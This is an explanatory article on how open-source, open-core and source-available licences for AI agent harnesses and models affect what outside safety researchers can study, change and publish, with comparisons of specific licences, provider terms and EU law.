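# Open-source, open-core and source-available AI software: what openness means and what it changes for safety research

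## What open source, open core and source-available mean

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a command, then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. Companies, universities and volunteers write this software and release it on different terms. Some let anyone copy, change and sell it. Some publish the code but forbid certain uses, and others release the program without its source code. These terms largely determine what outside safety researchers can learn about an agent and which experiments on it they can run and publish.

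### One agent, several licences

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, is a convenient example of an agent's parts. Its model, Gemini, runs on Google's computers, and outsiders can send it text but can't download it. The harness is the program around the model, which the user installs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Gemini CLI's harness comes with more than 35 tools, and users can add extensions, for instance through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. A hosted service answers the calls to the model.

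Whether Gemini CLI is open source depends on which part is meant, because its harness, model, extensions and service each have their own terms. The harness has an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, while the model is closed. Each extension has the licence its author chose. Google can change the service's terms, and did so in 2026. In May it announced a successor, Antigravity CLI, whose source it doesn't publish, and in June it ended Gemini CLI service for consumer accounts but kept it for enterprise customers. Users still kept their rights to the Apache-licensed code. Alibaba's Qwen Code is a fork of that code (a copy that others change and maintain separately), adapted to Alibaba's own models.

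### What makes software open source

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) states in its first sentence that "open source" means more than readable code, although people often take it to mean only that. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, maintains the definition and approves licences against it. The definition's ten criteria derive from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, and the current wording dates from 2007.

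An open-source licence has to give everyone four freedoms: to use the program for any purpose, to study it, to change it, and to share it with or without changes. Most of the criteria for such a licence prevent it from indirectly removing one of these freedoms. The source code has to come in the form a programmer would work on, so scrambled code doesn't count. The licence may not exclude any person or group. Everyone who receives the code gets the same rights without any further agreement, so they can't be required to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see it. These rights also apply to parts of the program, so someone who takes the permission system from an open-source agent and builds it into another program keeps the same rights over it.

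The OSI insists on the right to change and redistribute software because "the mere ability to read source isn't enough to support independent peer review." It says people also need to experiment with the code and share their modifications, which bears directly on research.

The ban on restricting fields of use is harder to accept for people who worry about misuse. A licence that forbade using an agent for cyberattacks would fail the definition, even if its author meant well. Open Future pointed out in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) that so-called responsible AI licences fail for this reason, because they list forbidden uses of a model. A licence may remind users of export laws, but it can't make compliance with them a condition.

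Open-source licences differ in their conditions. *Permissive* licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices, so a company may build a closed product on the code. *Copyleft* licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, also require anyone who shares a changed version to share it under the same licence. That condition covers only the work itself. The Open Source Definition forbids licences from requiring that other software shipped alongside the program be open too, which is one reason agents with mixed licences are so common.

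### Open core, source-available and closed

Many commercial products are only partly open source. Andrew Lampitt of Jaspersoft, a business software company, named this pattern "open core" in August 2008. In *Open-Core Licensing*, Lampitt (2009) wrote that he had only described what Jaspersoft and other successful vendors were already doing. According to the blog post *Open core model offers best opportunity* (2009), the vendor releases a free core, for example under the GPL, and sells premium features on top under a commercial licence. The vendor also owns all the copyrights in the core, so it can put later versions under another licence. In agent products, the paid part is often hosting, access management or audit logs.

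A *source-available* licence lets people read the code, and often run and change it, but it is not open source because it forbids some uses, typically selling the program as a hosted service. Open core began as a way to earn more than support fees. Source-available licences spread about a decade later, among database and infrastructure companies whose open code the large cloud providers had started to resell. GitHub's *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?* explains that customers like to buy all their computing from one supplier, so the cloud provider gets the customer relationship that the developer was counting on. MongoDB, a database company, responded in 2018 with the Server Side Public License (SSPL), under which anyone who offers the program as a service must open-source the software that runs the service. In the MongoDB announcement, its technology chief complained that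 cloud vendors "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community". Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, followed in January 2021 and named Amazon as the cause. Amazon forked the code that April and called its version OpenSearch, as Willison recounts in *Elasticsearch is open source again*. By 2024 Elastic judged that the change had worked, though painfully, and added an OSI-approved copyleft licence as a further option.

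In *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License*, the OSI's board described source-available software as a kind of proprietary software and accused vendors who call it open of deception. Mitchell (2021), in *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong*, a lawyer's reply published the next day, argued that the OSI's criticism of Elastic failed. Goodwin's *Moving Away from Open Source* (2024), a law firm's overview, notes that the SSPL doesn't prohibit hosting but makes it so burdensome that most firms would rather buy a commercial licence. The OSI's grouping is correct on legal rights but rather crude for research, since anyone can read the code of a source-available program and almost nobody can read that of a closed one.

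*Closed* software is everything else. Either the owner doesn't publish the source, or nobody may use it without the owner's permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, meets the second condition. Its source circulated after an exposure in March 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues read it, but the exposure didn't give anyone a licence to use it.

### Why "open source AI" is harder to define

The source of an ordinary program is the code that a person writes and a compiler turns into the program. Anyone who wants a different program edits that code. A language model has no equivalent text. Its developers write the code that trains it, but its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training computes from a large amount of data. Someone who wants a different model might retrain it on other data or adjust the existing weights, so it's not obvious whether the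 data or the weights should count as the source. The law doesn't settle this either. Open Future observes that the copyright status of model weights is still unclear, which makes it hard to say what an open licence for them would cover.

Some people think it is a mistake to try to define open-source AI as a whole. Amanda Brock told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that AI is a shifting market of products, like "cloud" or "mobile", and that a definition should treat each component separately. Brock chairs the industry body OpenUK but was speaking for herself.

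In October 2024, after a two-year process, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which keeps the four freedoms and sets three requirements for machine-learning systems.

- Code: the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences.
- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under OSI-approved terms. The OSI wrote "terms" because it doesn't yet know whether a licence is the right legal instrument.
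- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This means a full description of all the data, its origin and its processing, plus a list of what is publicly available and a list of what third parties provide or sell.

The list doesn't include the training data itself. When volunteers tested the definition, models such as Pythia and OLMo passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they were missing components, their legal terms didn't fit, or both.

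The OSI's decision not to require the release of training data divided the open-source community. At least 20 organisations endorsed the definition, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, as Cassel (2024) reported in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*. But Kuhn (2024), policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, wrote in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the OSI's meaning of the term now differs significantly from that of most software freedom advocates. Another critic argued on the OSI's own forum, in *OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, that the definition is inconsistent because it promises the freedom to study the system yet allows data that nobody outside can see. One objection circulating on LWN, a Linux news site, was that a loophole for data would devalue the term "open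 source" in every other context.

The OSI replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that training data isn't source code in the old sense, because nobody programs a model by writing its data. The volunteer groups that helped draft the definition had rated training and data-processing code as more important than the data for modifying a system. Much of the data also can't lawfully be shared. Hospitals can't hand out patient records, and a developer who may train on a text in one country may have no right to redistribute it in another. Requiring developers to release the data would limit open source AI to systems trained only on open data, which the OSI expects to be a tiny niche.

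This is a fair answer about *modifying* a model but a weaker one about *studying* it. The OSI partly concedes this, since the same document calls training data important for studying modern systems. The OSI has also described its data requirement inconsistently. *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, a post on a late draft, called training data "a benefit, not a requirement". The final text requires publicly available data to be listed, with directions for finding it. The FAQ goes further and says openly licensed data "must be shared". The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* summarised the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution isn't possible. Anyone checking a model against the definition should probably use the text of version 1.0.

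Open Future called the rule on data information a real advance because it sets a minimum that many "open" models do not meet. However, it would have reserved the name "open source" for systems whose data is also open.

### Open weights and open agent software

Little of this dispute concerns the software around the model. A harness is ordinary code whose source is what its programmers edit, and the Open Source Definition of 2007 applies to it without modification.

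"Open weights" means only that anyone can download the model's parameters, even if the developer hasn't published the code or data. Under the OSI's definition, such a model isn't yet open source, because the developer must also provide the training code and information about the training data. The program that runs a model, its harness, can be open when the model is closed. For example, OpenAI's Codex CLI is open source, but the OpenAI models it calls are not. A researcher can read and rewrite Codex CLI's rules on which commands need approval, but can't look inside the model that proposes the commands. A closed harness can also run on downloaded weights, in which case the researcher can examine the model but can't read or rewrite the harness's rules. The OSI applies the same requirements to a whole system as to its elements, so an open harness with a closed model doesn't qualify as open source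 AI, even though the harness itself is open-source software.

### The parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven harnesses, most of them for coding, and sorted their components into seven parts. The *agent loop* calls the model, carries out the action specified in its output, returns the result and controls when to stop. *Model integration* assembles the prompt and handles the model provider's protocol. The *tools* are the available actions, ranging from a single command line in the smallest system to 43 tools in Claude Code. *Memory and context* management selects what goes into the limited amount of text the model can process at once, and what persists between sessions. *Safety and permissions* code determines which actions run immediately, need the user's approval or are blocked, and it may confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent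 can access. *Orchestration* starts and coordinates further agents, though Aider, one of the older coding agents, deliberately omits it. *Extensions* are the plugins, settings and connections through which users and third parties add abilities.

None of this requires much code. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness, covers the seven in roughly 100 lines of Python, though it has no orchestration. Codex CLI has about 1.1 million lines of Rust.

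A harness is a finished program that someone installs and works inside. Developers import a library, such as LangChain or AutoGen, to build an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools that can alter something outside the model, select what the model sees according to the task, and have at least one control that does not depend on the model's compliance. A library that leaves the loop to the developer fails the first condition. The term *agent framework* covers both libraries and harnesses, although Macedo and Barbaste et al. use "framework" only for libraries.

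The distinction between harnesses and libraries is becoming less clear. Vendors now publish harnesses as packages that other programs can import, and LangChain's makers ship a harness of their own. The distinction still matters for studying safety in the source code, because a harness's published code contains the permission rules that its users get by default. With a library, many of those rules are in code that each developer writes on top of it, which may never be public.

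## What the licences let a researcher do

Anyone can read the permission rules in a published harness, but most safety experiments also require running and changing the code. Suppose a university team wants to know whether people approve fewer harmful commands when the permission prompt explains what each command will do. The team adds logging to a harness, rewrites the prompt and runs 10,000 tasks, with a second model simulating the user. It then publishes the results and posts its fork so that others can repeat the experiment. Later it might host the changed harness on a website for volunteers to try.

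The plan involves six activities: reading the code, running it at scale, changing it, publishing findings, sharing the changed version and hosting it for others. Copyright law gives a program's owner the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it, so the team needs a licence for most of these activities. It doesn't need one to publish findings, because copyright protects code and not facts about how the code behaves. A vendor that wants to prevent publication must prohibit it in a contract that the user accepts.

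| Terms (example) | Read | Run at scale | Change | Publish findings | Share the changed version | Host for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (OpenClaw, Codex CLI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Yes |
| AGPL-3.0 (Director-AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the AGPL | Yes, if users can get the changed source |
| Functional Source License, open source after two years (Crush) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except in a competing commercial product | Yes, except as a competing commercial service |
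| Business Source License 1.1, open source after four years at most (Directus) | Yes | Outside production | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the same licence | Only as far as the owner's added permission goes |
| Elastic License 2.0 (Phoenix) | Yes | Yes | Yes, except functions behind a licence key | Yes | Yes, with the notices | Not as a managed service |
| PolyForm Free Trial (OpenHands' enterprise code, spring 2026) | Yes | Under 32 days, to evaluate the software | Within the same limits | Yes | No | No |
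| Sustainable Use License (n8n) | Yes | For internal business or non-commercial use | Within the same limits | Yes | Free of charge, for non-commercial purposes | Free of charge, for non-commercial purposes |
| Closed package (Claude Code) | No | Within the vendor's terms | Settings and add-ons only | Yes, unless the terms forbid it | No | No |

### The experiment under each licence

The team can carry out its whole plan with Codex CLI, which is under Apache 2.0, or with OpenClaw, an agent under MIT that runs continuously on a user's own machine. The team has to keep the copyright and licence notices, and Apache 2.0 also requires a notice in each file it changes. Neither licence includes the right to use the product's name as a brand, so the fork should have its own name.

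The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) is a copyleft licence written with online services in mind. Under the ordinary GPL, a company can run a changed program on its own servers without sharing its changes, because it never gives anyone a copy. The AGPL requires anyone who runs a changed version to offer its source to the people who use it over a network. The team's 10,000 private runs create no obligations. Its website for volunteers would need a link to the changed code, which the team already planned to post.

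Companies mind this duty much more, and some will pay to avoid it. Director-AI, a tool that checks a model's output against a company's documents, is free under the AGPL, but its vendor also sells a commercial licence that, according to Director-AI's *Licensing & Pricing*, removes the duty to disclose source. For researchers, the AGPL has an advantage over MIT because a company that quietly weakened the permission checks in a hosted agent would have to show its users the code under the AGPL but not under MIT.

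Anaconda's *crush* lists Crush, a coding agent for the terminal, under the Functional Source License (FSL), with some parts under MIT. The FSL permits every purpose except a "Competing Use". The licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licences, defines this as making the software available to others in a commercial product or service that replaces the original, replaces another product the owner builds on it, or does substantially the same thing. The licence expressly permits internal use and non-commercial research, so the team can do everything it planned, including posting the fork. A safety company that sold access to a hardened Crush would breach the licence.

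Each FSL release becomes available under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence after two years, according to the licence's home page, Fair Source's *FSL*. A version of Crush from May 2026 will therefore be free of the competition clause in May 2028. Sentry, the error-monitoring company that introduced the licence, chose two years partly to protect users in case the company behind a program neglects it. The conversion is of limited use to safety research because few people will still be running the 2026 version by then, but it helps anyone who wants to study how permission systems developed.

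The Business Source License (BSL) restricts code for longer by default, four years, and its restrictions are stricter. People may copy, change and redistribute the code, but they may run it only outside production unless the owner adds a wider permission. The licence doesn't define production. Test runs on invented tasks seem to be allowed, but a website open to volunteers is harder to classify. Under the BSL text used by Directus, a platform for managing databases, a breach automatically ends the user's rights in every version of the program, according to ScanCode LicenseDB.

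Elastic License 2.0 has a shorter list of bans. Nobody may offer the program as a managed service, remove its notices, bypass its licence key or disable functions that the key protects. Arize released Phoenix, a program for recording and inspecting agents' runs, under this licence. The team could do everything except offer it as a service. A researcher who switched on a paid audit feature without a key, to see whether it worked, would break the rule about keys.

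n8n, a workflow tool in which users also build agents, wrote its own licence in 2022. The Sustainable Use License, whose text is in SPDX's *Sustainable Use License v1.0*, allows use and modification only for internal business purposes or for non-commercial or personal use. Anyone may pass the software on, but only free of charge and for non-commercial purposes. A university team is comfortably inside these limits. A company that sells safety tests is less so, because testing is its product and "internal business purposes" may not stretch that far. n8n's *Community license* does allow paid consulting, so auditing a client's own installation should be fine. The company invites anyone who is unsure to email it. It also says plainly that it doesn't call itself open source.

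The plan mostly fails under the licence that OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, used for its enterprise code. That licence, PolyForm Project's *PolyForm Free Trial License 1.0.0*, lets the team read and change the program but not distribute copies, so the team can't put the fork online. It's less clear whether the team could publish a file containing only its own added lines. The licence also permits use only "to evaluate whether the software suits a particular application", for less than 32 consecutive days. An experiment on how people respond to permission prompts doesn't clearly count as such an evaluation, even if the team finishes it in a week. Any breach ends the licence immediately.

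With Claude Code, the team would get a working package but no right to its source. It could still run the tasks, change the settings Anthropic offers, and log the agent's actions through hooks, which let users attach their own scripts to tool calls. But it couldn't rewrite the built-in prompt in the code and post the result, so other groups would have to reconstruct the experiment from its settings and scripts.

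### Where OpenHands puts the paid boundary

In spring 2026 the OpenHands repository was open source under the MIT licence, except for the `enterprise/` directory, which was source-available. Anyone could read the code in that directory but could run it for only a month without buying a licence. According to a copy of the directory's README, the limit was 30 days per calendar year. The PolyForm licence text sets the limit in consecutive days and has no yearly cap. The two documents therefore differ on whether a team could run a second trial in the same year, and a team planning one would do well to ask OpenHands.

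OpenHands has since split its work across several repositories, and its documentation, OpenHands' *Introduction*, advises people to check the licence in each one. Researchers should do the same for any open-core product. They should also keep a copy of the licence file from the exact version they tested, since the owner can change the terms for later ones. n8n, for instance, asks every contributor to sign an agreement that lets it change its licence without asking them again.

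The feature list in OpenHands' *Enterprise vs. Open Source* shows where the boundary runs. The open-source product, Agent Canvas, has the full range of agent functions, including sub-agents, outside tools and a free choice of model. Only Enterprise has:

- organisations with several users, and access control based on their roles
- single sign-on through SAML, a standard that companies use to manage logins
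- spending limits for users and organisations
- central logging of conversations
- a private marketplace for plugins.

Audit logs and access control are therefore on the paid side. Policy enforcement is harder to classify as paid or open. OpenHands' *From agents to systems* advertises "policy enforcement and execution controls" alongside central audit logs as part of governing agents at scale, but some of the code that judges an agent's individual actions is in the open development kit that every OpenHands product runs on. OpenHands' *Release Notes* for July 2026 list a new security analyser in that kit, along with a rule about getting consent before the agent discloses secrets. The same release added budgets and a usage dashboard for administrators to the enterprise server.

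An outside researcher can study and change how OpenHands decides whether a command is risky. It is much harder to study how a company with 500 developers would notice that one of their agents had misbehaved, because the tools for detecting this are in the part with the restrictive licence. The researcher could write a central log, but would then be testing that log rather than the one customers rely on.

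The enterprise code also replaces some of the open code when it runs. According to the spring 2026 README, enterprise components either sit on top of open ones, so that both are active and sometimes conflict, or override them, so that only the enterprise version is active. As a result, authentication differed between the versions. In the open version, users pasted in a personal GitHub access token, which the program stored in its settings. In the enterprise version, they signed in through GitHub, and the server issued a signed cookie and managed short-lived tokens. A paper on "OpenHands" ought to mention that a security finding about login in one version might not hold in the other.

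This boundary is only a minor obstacle to running the 10,000 tasks. The feature list marks REST APIs, which let other programs control the product, as an Enterprise feature. But the open development kit includes an Agent Server with its own API, according to OpenHands, and the team can use that to start its runs. A group that needs the enterprise functions can pay for them. Amplifying, a site that compares coding agents, lists a Teams plan at $500 a month for up to ten users, plus model and computing costs.

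AI Agent Assembly, which makes a layer for controlling what agents do, draws the line differently. Its stated rule is that enforcement is always open and that compliance and administration features are commercial. The policy engine, budget enforcement and basic audit log are under Apache 2.0. *Open Core Boundary*, published by the company, lists signed logs that reveal tampering, retention beyond 30 days and full role-based access as paid features. The company reasons that customers shouldn't have to take its word for how the policy engine evaluates rules. However, it offers the product only as a hosted service and says the open code is intended for inspection, contribution and integration. Apache 2.0 still lets anyone run that code, but a researcher who does so gets no help from the company and might not reproduce the service that customers use.

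OpenWork, a desktop agent product, keeps its organisation-wide controls in a source-available directory. Small organisations can otherwise use the directory free, but even they need a paid plan for desktop policies, the rules an administrator sets for users' machines, according to OpenWork's *Pricing and licensing*. The terms are still better for research than those of the PolyForm trial. OpenWork promises free use for development and testing, a 30-day evaluation of all features, and source code that will stay readable so that security teams can audit it before installing anything.

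n8n's boundary runs between individual files. Those with `.ee.` in their names are under a separate enterprise licence, which requires payment for production use. ScanCode LicenseDB's *The n8n Enterprise License* contains an unusual term for anyone who finds a flaw in them. A researcher may modify the code and publish a patch, but n8n keeps all rights in the patch, and other people may use it only if they hold a valid enterprise licence. Someone could thus publish a fix for n8n's paid access controls and have no right to run it in production.

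### Competition, reverse engineering and benchmarks

Bans on competing use can restrict research inside a company, depending on their wording. Sentry's original definition for the FSL covered use of the software "in or for" a competing commercial product. A company that built coding agents might have breached it by running an FSL-licensed agent in-house as a baseline for its own. The current wording covers only making the software available to others, so it doesn't restrict internal comparisons. This matters because companies that sell agents do a good deal of safety research on them.

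Model providers have competition clauses too. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), arguing for public AI infrastructure in *Position*, point out that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. If the team used its 10,000 transcripts to train a small model that flags dangerous commands, that monitor wouldn't look much like a competitor to a general-purpose chatbot, but the provider also sells models that can do this job. The team would be wise to get a written answer from the provider on whether the clause applies before releasing the monitor's weights.

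A ban on reverse engineering mainly affects closed programs, since anyone can read the source of a public one. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms forbade customers to reverse-engineer its services or use them to build competing ones. Anthropic distributed Claude Code as compressed JavaScript, which a patient programmer can partly reconstruct, so the obstacle to studying it was largely contractual. Some countries' laws permit certain kinds of reverse engineering despite such terms.

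Some software contracts also prohibit publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent. Programmers call these DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. Oracle then banned publishing benchmark results in its licence. None of the published licences in the table has such a clause. A negotiated enterprise contract might, so a team buying access to the paid part of an open-core agent should check for one before starting its experiment.

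### Responsible-AI licences

Most responsible-AI licences cover models, but a programmer can also add a list of forbidden uses to a program's licence. ccBT, a small file-sharing program, adds one to the GPL that bans discrimination, military purposes, disinformation and privacy violations, among other things. Users must comply with both the bans and the GPL, but the two seem to conflict, because the project itself summarises the GPL as granting the freedom to use the software for any purpose.

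The argument for these clauses is that they give an author some legal power over misuse. If a company builds a mass-surveillance product on an MIT-licensed agent, the agent's author has no legal grounds to object. Under a licence that forbids surveillance, the author can sue the company for infringement. Most companies would rather choose another agent than take that risk, so the clause can work without anyone going to court. It also states the author's view of acceptable use where company lawyers will read it.

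A licence clause that forbids harmful uses is unlikely to deter criminals, and the software's author will seldom find out who they are. The clause affects careful users more, including safety researchers. To measure how readily an agent produces disinformation, for example, researchers have to make it produce some. Unless the licence exempts research, they must guess whether this counts as a forbidden use, and a cautious university lawyer may well advise against the study.

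Vague wording makes the problem worse. Willison recorded in 2023 that the licence of GLM-130B, a Chinese language model, forbids acts that "may undermine China's national security and national unity". It also forbids harming "the public interest of society". A researcher who published a paper on what the model will and won't say about Chinese politics could arguably violate both rules. Licence authors can use the same kind of restriction to forbid surveillance or criticism.

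The case against use restrictions seems stronger for agent frameworks because they are easy to replace. A working harness can be as small as mini-SWE-agent, so a user who dislikes the terms can write a substitute in an afternoon or take an MIT-licensed one. A use restriction has more force on a powerful model, which is much harder to replace. A framework author who still wants a restriction could at least explicitly exempt security testing and research. That would make outside testing clearly lawful, though other projects still couldn't combine the software with GPL code.

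### Model providers' rules on outside harnesses

A harness's licence covers only the harness. A researcher who uses the harness to send prompts to a closed model also needs permission from the model's provider, which sets the price and decides which programs may connect.

Users usually pay for a model by subscription or through the API, the interface for other programs. A subscription has a fixed monthly price and includes the provider's own harness, while the API charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Tan and colleagues observe that people who use open harnesses such as OpenCode or OpenHands need API access for the best models, at several times the cost of a subscription. For a while, many users avoided this cost by connecting an outside harness to their subscription account.

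In February 2026, Anthropic changed its terms to ban the use of consumer login tokens in outside agents, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026). Developers also needed its approval to offer Claude subscription logins in their own products, as Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports. Anthropic began enforcement on 4 April with OpenClaw. Subscribers could keep using Claude there if they bought extra usage or switched to an API key, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

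Anthropic gave unsustainable demand as its reason. That is plausible, since flat pricing relies on most people taking breaks, and an agent like OpenClaw can work all night. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). The same article put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times, while TBPN Digest described subscription use as about ten times cheaper. The increase depends on how heavily someone used a flat-rate plan, so the higher figure probably describes agents that ran almost constantly.

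Google's users had similar trouble, with less warning. In *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people reported losing access after signing in through OpenClaw or OpenCode, including one who had been paying $250 a month. In another thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a user quoted terms for Google's Antigravity that prohibit using the service "in connection with products not provided by us". Another user blamed his ban on an extension that only tracked how much of his quota he had used. These reports give only the users' side, and they may be wrong about the cause. But if the last user is right, researchers can risk losing access by using even a simple measuring tool.

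TBPN Digest reported in February that OpenAI, by contrast, had left its subscriptions open to outside agents. They apparently remained open in July, when OpenHands' release notes listed a fix to make a new OpenAI model work with Codex logins.

Losing subscription access would barely affect the university team, because 10,000 tasks would exceed the limits of most plans anyway. It matters more to a student who wants to repeat 50 of those tasks. The cheapest way to use Claude is now inside Claude Code, but outsiders can't rewrite its built-in permission prompt. The fork the team posted needs the more expensive API. Researchers with small budgets therefore tend to move toward the harness they can change least.

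Tan and colleagues warn that providers' terms can also limit independent evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and the reproduction of results. Even when auditors receive API access for testing, the provider may monitor their use and be able to withdraw access. A study that asks an agent to run thousands of harmful commands could easily look like an attack to an automated monitor. The team can name the exact version of its fork that it tested, and anyone can run that version years later. With a closed model, researchers often can't verify which version answered their prompts, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers.

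A team can avoid these rules by running an open-weights model on its own computers. Crush works with local models, according to Amplifying's entry on it. The team then has to follow only the licences of the harness and the weights, and it can keep both unchanged for as long as it likes. But its findings will describe that combination of harness and model, and people who use the same harness with a closed model may get different results.

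## Laws that depend on openness

Some laws treat software differently depending on its licence. The European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both impose lighter duties for some open-source software. In the United States, the main relevant law bans breaking digital locks. It hardly affects open software, but it can affect researchers who test closed products.

### The AI Act's exemption for open systems

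Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that the AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences, with exceptions quoted in Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, practices that Article 5 bans, or systems subject to Article 50's transparency duties. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, Article 50 systems include any intended to interact directly with people and any that generate text, images, audio or video.

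Article 50 probably applies to most agents, since an agent converses with its user and produces text. The developer's duties under it are fairly light. People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and some generated content needs a machine-readable mark. The Act's open-source exemption, which Orrick calls "surprisingly limited", mostly removes duties that wouldn't have applied anyway, because the Act puts hardly any duties on a system that isn't high-risk, banned or covered by Article 50, whatever its licence.

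The high-risk duties are much heavier. Most were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 25(4) may be more useful to people who write agent frameworks. A company that builds a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, needs a written agreement with each component supplier about the information and technical help the supplier will provide. Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maintainer of an MIT-licensed agent library therefore doesn't need an agreement with a recruitment firm that builds on it.

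Under Recital 103, a component shouldn't benefit from these exceptions if its provider sells it or otherwise makes money from it, including through paid technical support, related services on a software platform, or most uses of personal data. (Recitals explain a law's articles and guide the courts, but don't create duties themselves.) Putting code in a public repository doesn't count as making money from it, and there is an exception for transactions between very small firms.

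### Lighter duties for open models

Under Article 53(2), the provider of an open general-purpose model doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

The European Commission interprets the conditions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the model needs a free and open-source licence, its provider may not monetise it, and its weights, architecture and usage information must be public. Models the Act classes as posing systemic risk don't qualify. Digital4Planet reads the guidelines as also ruling out licences that allow only non-commercial use. The guidelines aren't binding, but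 the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the Act treats openness as a single feature when each component of an AI system can be more or less open. It also argues that the Act missed an opportunity to require transparency about datasets in return for the lighter duties. The Act does require a summary of training content, which weakens this criticism a little, but a summary gives researchers much less than the data information in the OSI's definition. The paper's argument about components seems stronger for agents, because none of the conditions in Article 53(2) concerns the harness, the software that controls which of a model's commands are run. A model can therefore qualify as open while its harness is closed.

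### Three developers under the AI Act

Suppose a student publishes a harness under the MIT license as a hobby. The student charges nothing and hosts nothing, so it is doubtful that the harness is "on the market" in the Act's sense. A harness without a model may also not be a complete AI system. The student has little to worry about under the Act unless someone puts the harness to a high-risk or banned use.

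An open-core company that sells hosting for the same harness is close to one of recital 103's examples, a paid service on a software platform, so it should assume that the exemption doesn't cover the hosted version. The free core's position is less certain. The recital refers to services *related to* a component, which suggests that the core could lose its exemption too if the company sells hosting. The Commission's 2025 guidelines deal with models, so they apply to a harness only by analogy. In most cases the company would have the same Article 50 duties with or without the exemption. Compliance would be more expensive if it marketed the agent for something like hiring, and the exemption wouldn't help because the system would be high-risk.

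A source-available framework doesn't meet the exemption's first requirement, a free and open-source licence. According to Legal AIR's *Is Open Source AI exempt from transparency requirements?*, the Act counts a licence as free and open source if it lets people run, study, change and redistribute the software. n8n's licence doesn't qualify because it allows only internal business or non-commercial use. A release under the Functional Source License presumably qualifies once its two-year restriction ends. Until then, its vendor may have to sign the Article 25(4) agreements that an MIT-licensed competitor can skip.

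Article 2(6) separately excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, whatever their licence. The university team's modified harness would qualify during the experiment, whichever harness it started from. If the team later offered the fork as a general-purpose tool, it would need to check the other rules.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include most software that people install. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

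The EU Cyber Resilience Act's (CRA's) treatment of open source depends on business activity as well as the licence. The European Commission says the act covers open-source software only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. In July 2026 the Commission published 80 pages of guidance on this and other questions. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that commercial activity includes selling the software, offering a paid enterprise edition and using the software to make money from services. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning.

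The student with the MIT-licensed harness stays outside the CRA and can accept donations. Sorena's *Open Source Software*, a compliance vendor's guide, cites a recital under which accepting donations without intending to profit doesn't make a project commercial. The open-core company counts as a manufacturer, at least for its paid edition. It must assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. A company that sells a source-available framework has the same duties.

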